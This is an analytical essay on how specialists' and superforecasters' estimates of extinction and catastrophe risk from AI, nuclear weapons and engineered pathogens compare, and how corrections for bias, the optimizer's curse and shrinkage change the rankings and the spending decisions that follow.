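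One forecast on the list was so high that the years since count heavily against it. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a congressional hearing that there was a 20% chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year, or perhaps 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and suggested a figure about ten times lower. If the risk had stayed at 20% a year, the chance of nineteen years without such an explosion would have been 0.8¹⁹, or 1.4%. At 10% a year it would have been about 14%, so the record is weaker evidence against that figure.

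#### The warning for 2013

In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Two loopholes make the prediction harder to check than it sounds.

First, the forecast was conditional. WMD Commission (2010) restates it as what will happen "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". If no attack follows, the warning may have led governments to prevent one, or the danger may never have been so great, and the absence of an attack doesn't show which.

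The other loophole is what counts as an attack. *Statement of Senator Bob Graham* includes attacks with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, criticised the prediction because the estimate behind it could cover a single letter bomb that killed one or several people. Graham had pointed out a few weeks earlier that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people but cost billions of dollars. In April 2013 someone posted letters containing the poison ricin to the US president and a senator. The letters killed nobody, and whether they fulfil the prediction depends on how loosely one reads it.

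Terrorists did not carry out a mass-casualty nuclear or biological attack by the deadline. If "more likely than not" meant a 50% chance of an attack on that scale, and a sceptic had said 5%, this outcome favours the sceptic by about two to one. Together with the survey's proliferation forecasts, this is moderate evidence that security specialists in the 2000s overestimated the danger.

#### A case of underestimation

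AI specialists have a record of underestimating progress in their field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment between 2021 and 2023 in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores with the results. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where the real scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Lowering the AI experts' forecasts to correct for exaggeration would have made them less accurate.

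Underestimating AI's test scores doesn't show that AI specialists also underestimate the chance of a catastrophe. But errors about the pace of AI affect estimates of its risk. The experts on the 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If they still expect AI to improve more slowly than it will, their overall estimate of 5% is too low by their own reasoning.

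## What correcting the estimates does to AI's share and rank

The forecasts resolved so far don't settle whether specialists exaggerate the risk of extinction, so nobody knows how far to reduce their estimates, if at all. We can still calculate how a given reduction would change a risk budget.

### How a correction affects shares and ranks

Let *p*ᵢ be the specialists' estimate for hazard *i*, and suppose it is *k*ᵢ times too high. The corrected estimate is *p*ᵢ / *k*ᵢ, and the corrected share is

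share of hazard *i* = (*p*ᵢ / *k*ᵢ) / (*p*₁ / *k*₁ + *p*₂ / *k*₂ + … + *p*ₙ / *k*ₙ)

If every field exaggerates by the same factor *k*, correcting the estimates doesn't change AI's share of the total, because the 1/*k* in each term cancels. For example, the tournament specialists' medians for extinction by 2100 were 3% for AI, 1% for engineered pathogens and 0.55% for nuclear weapons. They add up to 4.55%, so AI's share is 66%. Dividing all three by eight lowers the total to 0.57% but leaves AI's share at 66%.

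If every estimate is off by the same number of percentage points, correcting them changes the shares but not the order. If each of the three estimates were half a point too high, the corrected figures would be 2.5%, 0.5% and 0.05%, and AI's share would rise to 82%.

When the factors differ, AI stays ahead of a rival as long as its corrected estimate is the larger of the two. Rearranging that condition shows that AI loses its place only if

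*k*(AI) / *k*(rival) > *p*(AI) / *p*(rival)

If AI's uncorrected estimate is five times the rival risk's, correcting both estimates puts AI below the rival only if AI specialists exaggerate more than five times as much as the rival's specialists do. Showing that AI specialists exaggerate, or even that they exaggerate the most, isn't enough to show that AI ranks lower.

AI's share of the total risk falls if correcting the estimates shrinks AI's risk by a larger factor than the total, and rises if it shrinks AI's risk by a smaller factor. The share can fall without any change in AI's rank.

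### The tournament's estimates after correction

If the superforecasters were exactly right, the correction factor for each hazard would be the gap between their estimate and that of the hazard's own specialists in the 2022 tournament.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Factor | Superforecasters | Share before correction | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | | | | | |
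| AI | 3% | 7.9 | 0.38% | 66% | 82% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 7.4 | 0.074% | 12% | 16% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 100 | 0.01% | 22% | 2% |
| **Catastrophe** | | | | | |
| AI | 12% | 5.6 | 2.13% | 52% | 31% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 2.0 | 4% | 35% | 58% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 3.75 | 0.8% | 13% | 12% |

For extinction, the correction cuts the total from 4.55% to 0.464%, a factor of 9.8. AI's own factor is 7.9, so its estimate shrinks by less than the total does and its share goes up:

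before: 3 / (3 + 0.55 + 1) = 66%

after: 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.074 + 0.01) = 82%

For catastrophe, the total falls from 23% to 6.93%, a factor of only 3.3, while AI's estimate falls by a factor of 5.6:

before: 12 / (12 + 8 + 3) = 52%

after: 2.13 / (2.13 + 4 + 0.8) = 31%

The same correction, from the same people, therefore strengthens AI's first place on one outcome but removes it on the other. Comparing AI with each other risk separately shows why.

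| Outcome and rival | AI's estimate / rival's | AI's factor / rival's | First after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, nuclear weapons | 5.5 | 1.1 | AI |
| Extinction, engineered pathogens | 3 | 0.08 | AI |
| Catastrophe, nuclear weapons | 1.5 | 2.8 | Nuclear weapons |
| Catastrophe, engineered pathogens | 4 | 1.5 | AI |

Specialists rate AI as slightly more likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, and the gap between their estimates and superforecasters' is almost three times as large for AI. They rate AI as much more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but the gap for extinction is nearly the same for both risks.

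A reader who trusts the specialists and the superforecasters equally might take the geometric mean of their medians, which is the halfway point on a logarithmic scale. AI's share of the extinction risk is then 78%, but the risk of catastrophe is slightly higher from nuclear weapons (5.7%) than from AI (5.1%). The two catastrophic risks are equal about 39% of the way from the specialists' medians to the superforecasters' on that scale, and nuclear weapons rank first beyond that point.

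#### Without the pathogen estimate

The factor of 100 for engineered pathogens depends on seven specialists, so it is worth checking how much of the result comes from that row. Leaving pathogens out gives

extinction: 3 / 3.55 = 85% before, 0.38 / 0.454 = 84% after

catastrophe: 12 / 20 = 60% before, 2.13 / 6.13 = 35% after

AI's share of extinction risk rises only because the correction nearly eliminates pathogen risk. If the pathogen factor were 10, roughly what it was before the tournament, AI's share would rise only from 66% to 69%. AI's fall in the catastrophe budget doesn't depend on pathogens.

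Pathogens are also more likely than nuclear war to overtake AI as the top extinction risk. Williams reports that biorisk specialists' estimate is 1%, a third of the AI specialists' 3%, whereas the nuclear specialists' estimate is less than a fifth of the AI figure. If AI specialists exaggerate by a factor of 7.9, but biorisk specialists are right because they know about dangers they can't safely discuss, engineered pathogens would come first, at 1% compared with AI's 0.38%. With the same correction to the AI estimate, AI stays first only if biorisk specialists exaggerate by a factor of at least 2.6 (7.9 / 3). The tournament's figures are weak evidence that they do.

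#### Other standards and other dates

Another correction replaces specialists' estimates with those of experts in other fields. Their median for nuclear extinction was 0.19%, so AI would lose first place to nuclear weapons only if experts outside AI gave AI extinction a median below 0.19%. That is half of even the superforecasters' estimate, and the experts' high estimates for extinction from any cause make such a low median very unlikely. For nuclear catastrophe, specialists and experts in other fields both gave a median of 8%. AI would stay first if experts outside AI gave AI catastrophe a median above 8% and drop to second if they gave one below. Hadshar doesn't report that median, so this correction leaves AI's rank for catastrophe open.

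The ranking also depends on the date. Dividing the AI medians Hadshar reports by the Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear medians gives the ratios below. A ratio above 1 means AI ranks above nuclear risk.

| AI's estimate / nuclear estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, specialists in each field | 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
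| Extinction, specialists in each field | 1 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.1 | 3 | 5.1 |

For 2030, no group's figures put AI first, and the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe. These forecasts date from October 2022, and both groups underestimated AI progress, so the 2030 figures are the most likely to be out of date. For extinction by 2050, the gap between specialists and superforecasters is three times as large for AI as for nuclear war. But the specialists' estimate for AI is nine times their estimate for nuclear war, so AI stays ahead after correcting for both gaps.

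### Budgets that mix two groups' figures

A risk budget that mixes estimates from different groups can contain a larger error than the one a correction would remove. Dividing the AI specialists' 3% by the superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear weapons makes AI look 40 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The ratio is 5.5 if both figures come from specialists and 5.1 if both come from superforecasters. The mixed comparison multiplies the specialists' ratio by 7.4 because it replaces the nuclear specialists' estimate with the superforecasters', which is lower by that factor.

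Comparing the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI with the nuclear specialists' 0.55% for nuclear weapons reverses the ranking, putting nuclear weapons first by 1.4 to 1. Someone could therefore use the same tournament to rank AI above or below nuclear weapons by choosing which group's estimate to use for each risk.

Hadshar's comparison of the tournament's forecasts for different hazards gives both groups' medians for AI but only the superforecasters' medians for everything else. The labels are clear, but a reader who prefers experts could easily mix the two groups by accident, using the experts' figure for AI and the superforecasters' figures for the rest. AI's share of the extinction risk from the three hazards would then be 97%, higher than either group's figures imply.

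Correcting only some of the rows causes the same problem. The tournament didn't measure a gap for climate change, so a budget-maker has no factor to divide that estimate by. Suppose the budget includes climate at Ord's 0.1%, which is 2% of the total before the correction. If the budget-maker replaces only the other three figures with the superforecasters', climate's share rises to 18% and it overtakes nuclear weapons, without any new evidence about the climate.

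Combining results from different surveys of specialists can also affect AI's rank. The 2026 expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, below the 8% that nuclear specialists gave in 2022 for a nuclear catastrophe. These figures rank nuclear weapons above AI even before any correction for exaggeration. But the organisers recruited the two groups so differently that the comparison is little help in judging which hazard is worse.

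In a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, a single group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% for AI, 1% for nuclear war and about 2% for biological causes. These estimates make AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, much the same ratio as in the tournament, and give it 62% of the combined risk from the three.

#### Ord's hundredfold difference

Ord's table gives AI 10% and nuclear war 0.1%, a ratio of 100 to 1. In the superforecasters' forecasts, the ratio is 5 to 1. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between hazards, which isn't true of AI and nuclear war but is roughly true of nuclear war and natural hazards. Nuclear war is 10 times as likely as natural hazards in Ord's table and 17 times as likely in the superforecasters' forecasts.

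Ord's ratio differs from the specialists' for two reasons. The AI estimate is 3.3 times the AI specialists', and the nuclear estimate is 5.5 times lower than the nuclear specialists':

5.45 × 3.33 × 5.5 = 100

Most of the difference therefore comes from Ord's low figure for nuclear war. If every row in the budget came from people who exaggerate the hazard they study, the nuclear figure would be high too.

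Own-field bias could still explain part of the ratio if Ord thinks about AI as an AI specialist does and about nuclear war as an outsider does. Ord's nuclear estimate of 0.1% is consistent with this, since it is close to the superforecasters' 0.074%. But the tournament's general existential-risk experts, whose work most resembles Ord's, put nuclear extinction at 0.7%. The bias would also be too small to explain the whole ratio. The superforecasters' ratio is 5.1 to 1, and the AI specialists' estimate of AI risk is 7.9 times the superforecasters'. Multiplying the two, with no exaggeration about nuclear war, gives about 41 to 1. Ord's broader definition of the outcome may explain the remaining factor of 2.5.

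Dividing Ord's AI estimate by 7.9 and leaving his others unchanged would lower it to 1.3%. AI would still be 13 times as likely as nuclear war, but it would fall behind engineered pandemics, at 3.3%. As in the tournament's figures, AI could more easily lose first place to pathogens, if their estimate went uncorrected, than to nuclear war under any plausible correction.

### The optimizer's curse

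A stronger argument for reducing AI's estimate by more than the others doesn't require AI specialists to be biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the highest, they should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option is more likely to come first if its estimate happens to be too high, so the winning estimate tends to be too high.

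Suppose three hazards are equally probable and the errors in their estimates are independent, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The highest of the three estimates will then be too high by 0.85 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of seven. With ten hazards the factor is about 35. If one hazard is much more probable than the rest, its estimate will usually be the highest even without an upward error, so the effect is smaller. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper replaces some faulty simulation results but confirms this pattern.

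If the errors are equally large for every option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best guess, but its estimate is too high. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that the person choosing hasn't necessarily chosen badly but will be too optimistic about the result. In a risk budget, correcting for this would lower AI's figure but leave its rank unchanged.

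A ranking of risks is doubtful when some estimates are much noisier than others. An estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 is more likely to reach the top by accident than one that is rarely wrong by more than a factor of three. The blog post *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) argues that hazards with better evidence, such as asteroids and nuclear war, may therefore rank unfairly low compared with speculative ones such as AI.

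The title comes from a simulation in which a researcher examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law in which a risk ten times as large is ten times as rare. Each estimate contains a random error, and titotal chose its standard deviation, two orders of magnitude, after looking at how widely experts disagree. The researcher then picks the threat with the highest estimate, and in the median run that estimate is 60,000 times too high.

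This result reflects the model's assumptions, as titotal largely acknowledges. The smallest risk in the model is one in ten million, which leaves only a 0.1% chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%. Any estimate above 1% is therefore almost certain to be an error. The model also treats errors as independent, whereas forecasters in the tournament who gave one hazard a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. An error shared across hazards raises all the estimates without changing their order.

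### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate before comparing them, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The adjustment is a form of shrinkage: it moves an estimate towards a prior expectation, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. It is easiest to do in base-10 logarithms, where 1% is −2 and 0.01% is −4:

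adjusted estimate = *m* + *w* × (*x* − *m*), with *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *x* is the specialists' estimate, *m* and *τ* are the centre and spread of the prior, and *σ* is the noise in the estimate. The weight *w* is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

Suppose a sceptic expects a typical proposed cause of extinction to have a probability of about 0.01%, give or take one order of magnitude, so *m* is −4 and *τ* is 1. The sceptic thinks the noise is 1.5 for AI and 0.75 for nuclear war. The weights are 1 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.31 for AI and 1 / (1 + 0.5625) = 0.64 for nuclear war. The specialists' estimates of 3% and 0.55% are −1.52 and −2.26 in logarithms, so

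AI: −4 + 0.31 × 2.48 = −3.24, or about 0.06%

nuclear war: −4 + 0.64 × 1.74 = −2.89, or about 0.13%

After the correction, nuclear war's estimated chance of causing extinction is twice AI's, although its original estimate was less than a fifth of AI's. This reversal depends on the difference in noise. If the noise is 1 for both, each estimate gets a weight of 0.5, and the corrected figures are 0.17% for AI and 0.07% for nuclear war. AI still ranks higher, but its estimate is 2.3 times nuclear war's instead of 5.5 times. If the noise for nuclear war is 0.75, the noise for AI has to exceed about 1.1 for nuclear war to rank higher.

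#### Evidence that AI estimates are noisier

There are good reasons to think AI estimates are less reliable. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* contrasts them with estimates for climate change, where researchers can draw on tested models, past temperature changes and precise concepts. Work on AI risk relies more on analogies, abstract arguments and observations of systems that may differ greatly from later ones. The essay also quotes Ord's description of AI as "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

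Forecasters also disagree more about AI, and the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* gives a measure of the noise. If the forecasts followed a normal distribution in logarithms, those percentiles would be 3.29 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviations would be

AI: log₁₀(489,000) / 3.29 = 1.7

nuclear weapons: log₁₀(5,760) / 3.29 = 1.1

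Using these as the noise produces another reversal, but a smaller one, with AI at 0.04% and nuclear war at 0.06%.

However, the extra disagreement about AI is nearly all among people who gave it a tiny probability. If the noise is measured from only the upper half of the forecasts, it is 0.95 for AI and 0.97 for nuclear weapons, and AI keeps its lead.

| How the noise is estimated | AI noise | Nuclear noise | AI after shrinkage | Nuclear war after shrinkage |
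|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's assumption | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Equal noise | 1 | 1 | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Spread of all forecasts | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Spread of the upper half | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.20% | 0.08% |

It isn't obvious which half of the forecasts is the better guide. The upper half shows how far the more worried forecasters' estimates exceed the typical one, and there AI and nuclear weapons look alike. But if the people who gave AI one chance in a million are right, most other forecasts are too high by several orders of magnitude, and the upper half doesn't show that.

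#### Disagreement and error

Disagreement is also a poor measure of error, because people can agree and all be wrong. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares estimates from 241 language models and 1,321 AI researchers of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%.

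If we treat that spread as the noise, the standard deviation is only 0.2. Shrinking the models' 10% towards the sceptic's 0.01% would then lower it only to 7.7%, because the calculation treats the models as extremely reliable. It is more likely that they agree because they learned from much the same text. A small field whose members read each other's work may likewise look precise because nobody in it disagrees.

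Nuclear estimates may be noisier than the sceptic's 0.75 suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that most of the tournament's participants started from a count of zero past nuclear catastrophes, while others started from one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team wrote that such choices change the result by "an order of magnitude, or even more". The forecasters then had to judge how dangerous the Cold War's near misses had been and whether nuclear winter would happen. Nearly 80 years with nuclear weapons have produced plenty of evidence about whether countries use them, but hardly any about whether a large nuclear war would kill everyone.

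The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the doubts about AI estimates furthest. If it is right, the specialists' 3% estimate is so noisy that it deserves almost no weight. Readers would then be left with their prior, the probability they held before consulting the specialists, rather than with zero. The sceptic's prior is 0.01%.

#### The choice of prior

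The result in the example depends heavily on the sceptic's prior of 0.01%. With the same unequal noise, a prior centred on 1% gives 1.4% for AI and 0.7% for nuclear war, so AI stays first. Nuclear war ranks first only if the sceptic expects a typical candidate for human extinction to have a probability below about 0.11%.

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* suggests that some people who worry about AI start from a probability not far below 50% and look for evidence that would lower it, while others start low and want to be argued up. One commenter on the essay thinks 50% might be a reasonable starting point if people build technology more powerful than humans. Another argues that the right starting figure can't be more than about 2%, because so many things could sound threatening at first. Even 2% is well above the point at which the order changes, though neither commenter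 was estimating the centre of a distribution like the sceptic's.

Forecasters also need not use the same prior for both hazards. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 without causing a catastrophe, so a lower prior might be reasonable for them than for a technology with no comparable record.

Specialists may also have applied some scepticism already. If an AI researcher first thought the risk was 20%, then remembered how rarely predicted disasters happen and settled on 3%, shrinking the 3% would count that rarity twice. Nobody knows how many specialists reason like this. Superforecasters commonly begin with the historical frequency of similar events, so the objection applies more strongly to their estimates.

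#### Medians and means

Even with the sceptic's prior and noise, the reversal depends on comparing medians. Shrinkage leaves a range of plausible probabilities around each adjusted figure, and the range is wider for AI because its estimate is less reliable. A wide range on a logarithmic scale has a long upper tail, which raises the mean far above the median. The conversion from one to the other is

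mean = median × exp(2.65 × *v*), with *v* = *τ*²*σ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

where 2.65 is half the square of the natural logarithm of 10. For AI, *v* is 0.69 and the mean is 6.3 times the median. For nuclear war, *v* is 0.36 and the mean is 2.6 times the median. The means are about 0.36% for AI and 0.34% for nuclear war, practically a tie, with AI slightly ahead. Using the spread of all the tournament's forecasts instead gives means of 0.30% and 0.26%.

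The mean is the right figure for someone who has to state a single probability. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* illustrates this with two slot machines. Each either always pays out or never does, and each has a 10% chance of being the kind that pays. A player can investigate the first machine and will probably learn that it never pays, but can't learn anything about the second, which has no markings. If the first turns out never to pay, the player should prefer the second because it still has a 10% chance of paying, even though its median payout is zero. In the same way, people could expect better evidence to make them less worried about AI and still be right to rank it first until they have that evidence.

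*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's advice to rank options by their adjusted means, which in this example puts AI and nuclear war level. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that the distribution around a central estimate of AI risk matters at least as much as the estimate itself. A wide distribution can support either a lower or a higher figure for the risk, because its median can be low while its mean is several times higher.

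#### Generalists who also put AI first

Generalists also rank AI as the most likely cause of human extinction by 2100, which suggests that it leads not only because its specialists exaggerate. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is five times their estimate for nuclear weapons. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar ranking from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. In March 2026, Metaculus's mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%. AI accounted for about three percentage points of that, or 60%.

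Metaculus users are a self-selected group with an interest in technology, and both groups of generalists have read many of the same arguments as the specialists, so their rankings aren't independent evidence. The rankings are better evidence against own-field bias than against the optimizer's curse, since a generalist's estimate for AI can be just as noisy as a specialist's. Shrinking the superforecasters' medians with the sceptic's prior and unequal noise gives 0.031% for AI and 0.036% for nuclear war, another narrow reversal. If means are used instead of medians, AI leads by two to one.

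## Decisions that depend on the size of the risk

A foundation with $100 million to divide among hazards needs to know only how the risks compare, so an exaggeration by the same factor in every field would not change its decision. The same exaggeration could mislead a government deciding whether to spend $100 million or $10 billion, or whether to slow down a technology, because the government has to weigh the risk against other priorities, such as hospitals or economic growth.

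Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify preventing catastrophes, without any special concern for the distant future. An online essay, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, applies their method to the superforecasters' forecasts, valuing each expected American death at $7 million and discounting the future by 3% a year. On these assumptions, a 1% relative reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is worth $8.4 billion to the US government, and the same reduction in nuclear risk is worth $21 billion. The author admits they have not checked the calculations.

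These values rise in proportion to the probability. The specialists' forecasts for 2050 (5% for AI and 3.4% for nuclear weapons) raise them to about $58 billion and $39 billion. AI then ranks first because its gap is larger. But the nuclear figure also nearly doubles, and so does the most that a government should pay.

### Whether to speed up science

Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to work out whether faster science is worth having if it also brings engineered pandemics closer. Clancy compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. A year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25% and life expectancy by about ten weeks. Clancy assumes that these benefits take 74 years to arrive: 20 for a discovery to become a technology and 54 for the technology to spread around the world.

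In the model, biology advances enough by about 2038 for small groups to design deadly viruses, and everyone's yearly risk of death goes up and stays up. An extra year of science brings that date forward by a year.

Clancy's simplest version considers a child born when the danger begins and, later, a grandchild. Let *U* be the wellbeing in one lifetime and *d* the extra yearly risk of death. One more year of danger costs 2*dU*, because if the child dies the grandchild is never born. Only the grandchild benefits from the science, gaining 0.125% in lifetime wellbeing from higher income and 0.261% from better health. Costs and benefits are equal when

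2*dU* = (0.125% + 0.261%) × *U*, so *d* ≈ 0.19%

The fuller models put the break-even at 0.13–0.15% a year. For comparison, Covid-19 killed roughly 0.1% of the world's population in 2021.

| | Superforecasters | Biorisk specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on a dollar spent on science | 68 | 48 |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
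| Value of the future above which a pause is better | About 19,000 years | 95 years |

The returns come from Clancy's preferred model, where a return of 1 equals the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. With no new danger, the return would be 69. The specialists' estimate of the extra risk of death is 18 times the superforecasters', but still less than a third of the break-even level. So if deaths are the only harm counted, science is worth having whichever group is right.

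Extinction changes the answer because it would also destroy any future that would have followed. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. Anyone who values it at more than 95 such years should prefer the pause on the specialists' figures, but the threshold rises to about 19,000 years on the superforecasters' figures. Many people would choose a value between the two, so their decision depends on which group they believe. The 95-year threshold depends on the specialists' extinction estimate, which comes from only seven people.

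Clancy gives the superforecasters a three in four chance of being right, mainly because of the selection argument and their skill at predicting other people's answers. Another reason is a 2014 project in which biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one occurred. The miss is small, because a true average of 2.75 would produce one attack or none about a quarter of the time.

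Trusting the superforecasters three to one doesn't settle the matter in their favour. The expected yearly risk of extinction is

0.75 × 0.00016% + 0.25 × 0.0229% ≈ 0.0058%

which is 36 times the superforecasters' own figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the specialists are right. The break-even value of the future falls from 19,000 years to about 490.

Clancy has two further reasons for optimism. The dangerous discoveries may already have been made, in which case a pause would achieve nothing, and faster science might produce defences sooner. Clancy gives each an even chance, which leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. If the other cases count as neutral, the break-even rises to roughly 2,000 years, still far below the superforecasters' figure. Clancy accepts that such a rare case could dominate the decision, but doesn't want to push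 a model so far beyond historical experience, and recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

### An extra $10,000 and the first $50 billion

Even when only relative figures matter, a hazard's share of the risk isn't the share of the money it should get. Hadshar reports that, in surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide three things among the hazards: an additional $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes.

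In both surveys, experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI on the first two questions. AI also came first on the $50 billion question, except among superforecasters in the final survey, who put nuclear weapons first and AI second. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they would still have given more of an extra $10,000 to AI.

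Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded. Suppose that raising spending on any hazard by 1% cuts its risk by the same small percentage. An extra dollar then reduces a hazard's risk in proportion to

probability of the hazard / money already spent on it

By this rule, the next dollar should go to AI if existing spending on AI risk is less than 53% of spending on nuclear risk, using the superforecasters' catastrophe forecasts (2.13 / 4), or less than 150%, using the specialists' (12 / 8). If the world spends a tenth as much on AI risk as on nuclear risk, the next dollar should go to AI under either group's forecasts, so the own-field gap doesn't change the decision. The size of the risk matters much more when nobody has spent anything on it.

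The wording of the questions could also explain the answers. The $10,000 question was about "X-risk", short for existential risk, while the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk. The superforecasters thought AI was more likely to cause extinction and nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe, so they may have just answered each question as asked. The $50 billion question also describes a world without any current efforts to prevent a nuclear war, where the risk could be well above the 4% estimated for a world with arms control.

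Neither explanation covers whether money can reduce the risk. Hadshar points out that if nothing can be done about AI risk, its size is irrelevant to how people should spend their money.

### Ways to use both groups' estimates

The simplest precaution is to take every hazard's figure from the same group. This prevents the kind of mismatch that made AI look 40 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. But each hazard's share will be accurate only if the group's errors are similar for every hazard, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than specialists did. Using one group also doesn't correct any error in that group's total.

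Another option is to print the specialists' and outsiders' figures side by side for every hazard. Readers can then see that AI's share of the catastrophe risk is 52% on one set of figures and 31% on the other. But people still have to choose which figures to use, and they will be tempted to choose the ones that suit them. Readers may also assume that the true risk lies between the two figures, when it could lie outside them, just as AI test scores turned out higher than both groups forecast.

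A budget-maker who needs a single number can average the two groups' log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. For extinction through AI by 2100, the specialists' 3% is odds of 0.0309 and the superforecasters' 0.38% is odds of 0.0038:

√(0.0309 × 0.0038) ≈ 0.011, or a probability of about 1.1%

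The ordinary average of the two groups' estimates is 1.7%. The log-odds average makes sense if both groups are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and each is off by some factor. But if one group is exactly right and nobody knows which, the ordinary average is the probability to act on. Both averages weight the groups equally, and someone who agrees with Clancy would give the superforecasters more weight.

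Averaging the two groups' forecasts can't remove an error that both groups share. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, pooling many people's forecasts improved accuracy because individual mistakes partly cancel, but averaging only two group medians cancels much less error.

The remaining method is to make the decision twice, once with each group's figures, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, there is no need to decide which group is right. Clancy's result for deaths alone holds with either group's figures. When the answers differ, as they do for extinction, the method shows that the decision depends on whose figures are used, but not which decision to make. Even when the answers agree, they could be wrong if both groups' figures are wrong.

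### One spending decision worked through

Jones has studied two decisions about existential risk from AI. An earlier model dealt with how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The online essay *The AI Dilemma*, which summarises and extends that model, shows that people have less reason to accept a high risk if the economy would also grow without advanced AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and considers how much the United States should spend on making it safer.

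In the model, a typical American gives up some income to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times a person's annual consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. Half the risk can't be removed by any amount of spending, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If the risk is 1% and would occur in ten years, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then. The best share falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%, because even the first dollar would then do more good as ordinary consumption.

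The tournament's forecasts of extinction through AI by 2050 covered 28 years, so the closest of Jones's cases is a risk that falls due in 20. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, the first dollar is worth spending only if

13.9 × 0.5 × risk × 73.6 > 1

which requires a risk above about 0.20%. Here 13.9 measures how effective spending is over the 20 years, 0.5 is the removable half of the risk, and 73.6 is the discounted value of the life a person would have left, in years of consumption.

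| Estimate used | Extinction through AI by 2050 | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0 |
| Average of the two in log-odds | 0.18% | 0 |
| Ordinary average | 0.57% | 6.6% |
| AI specialists | 1.1% | 10.8% |

How much to spend depends heavily on whose risk estimate is used. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion, so spending over $3 trillion a year would be justified under the specialists' estimate and no spending would be justified under the superforecasters'. Even someone who gives the two groups equal weight has to choose between two kinds of average, and that choice changes the justified spending by about $2 trillion a year.

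Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the simulations. But the simulations drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, so only 1.5% of them used a risk below the superforecasters' 0.03%. The finding that large spending is usually justified therefore gives someone who believes the superforecasters little reason to support such spending.

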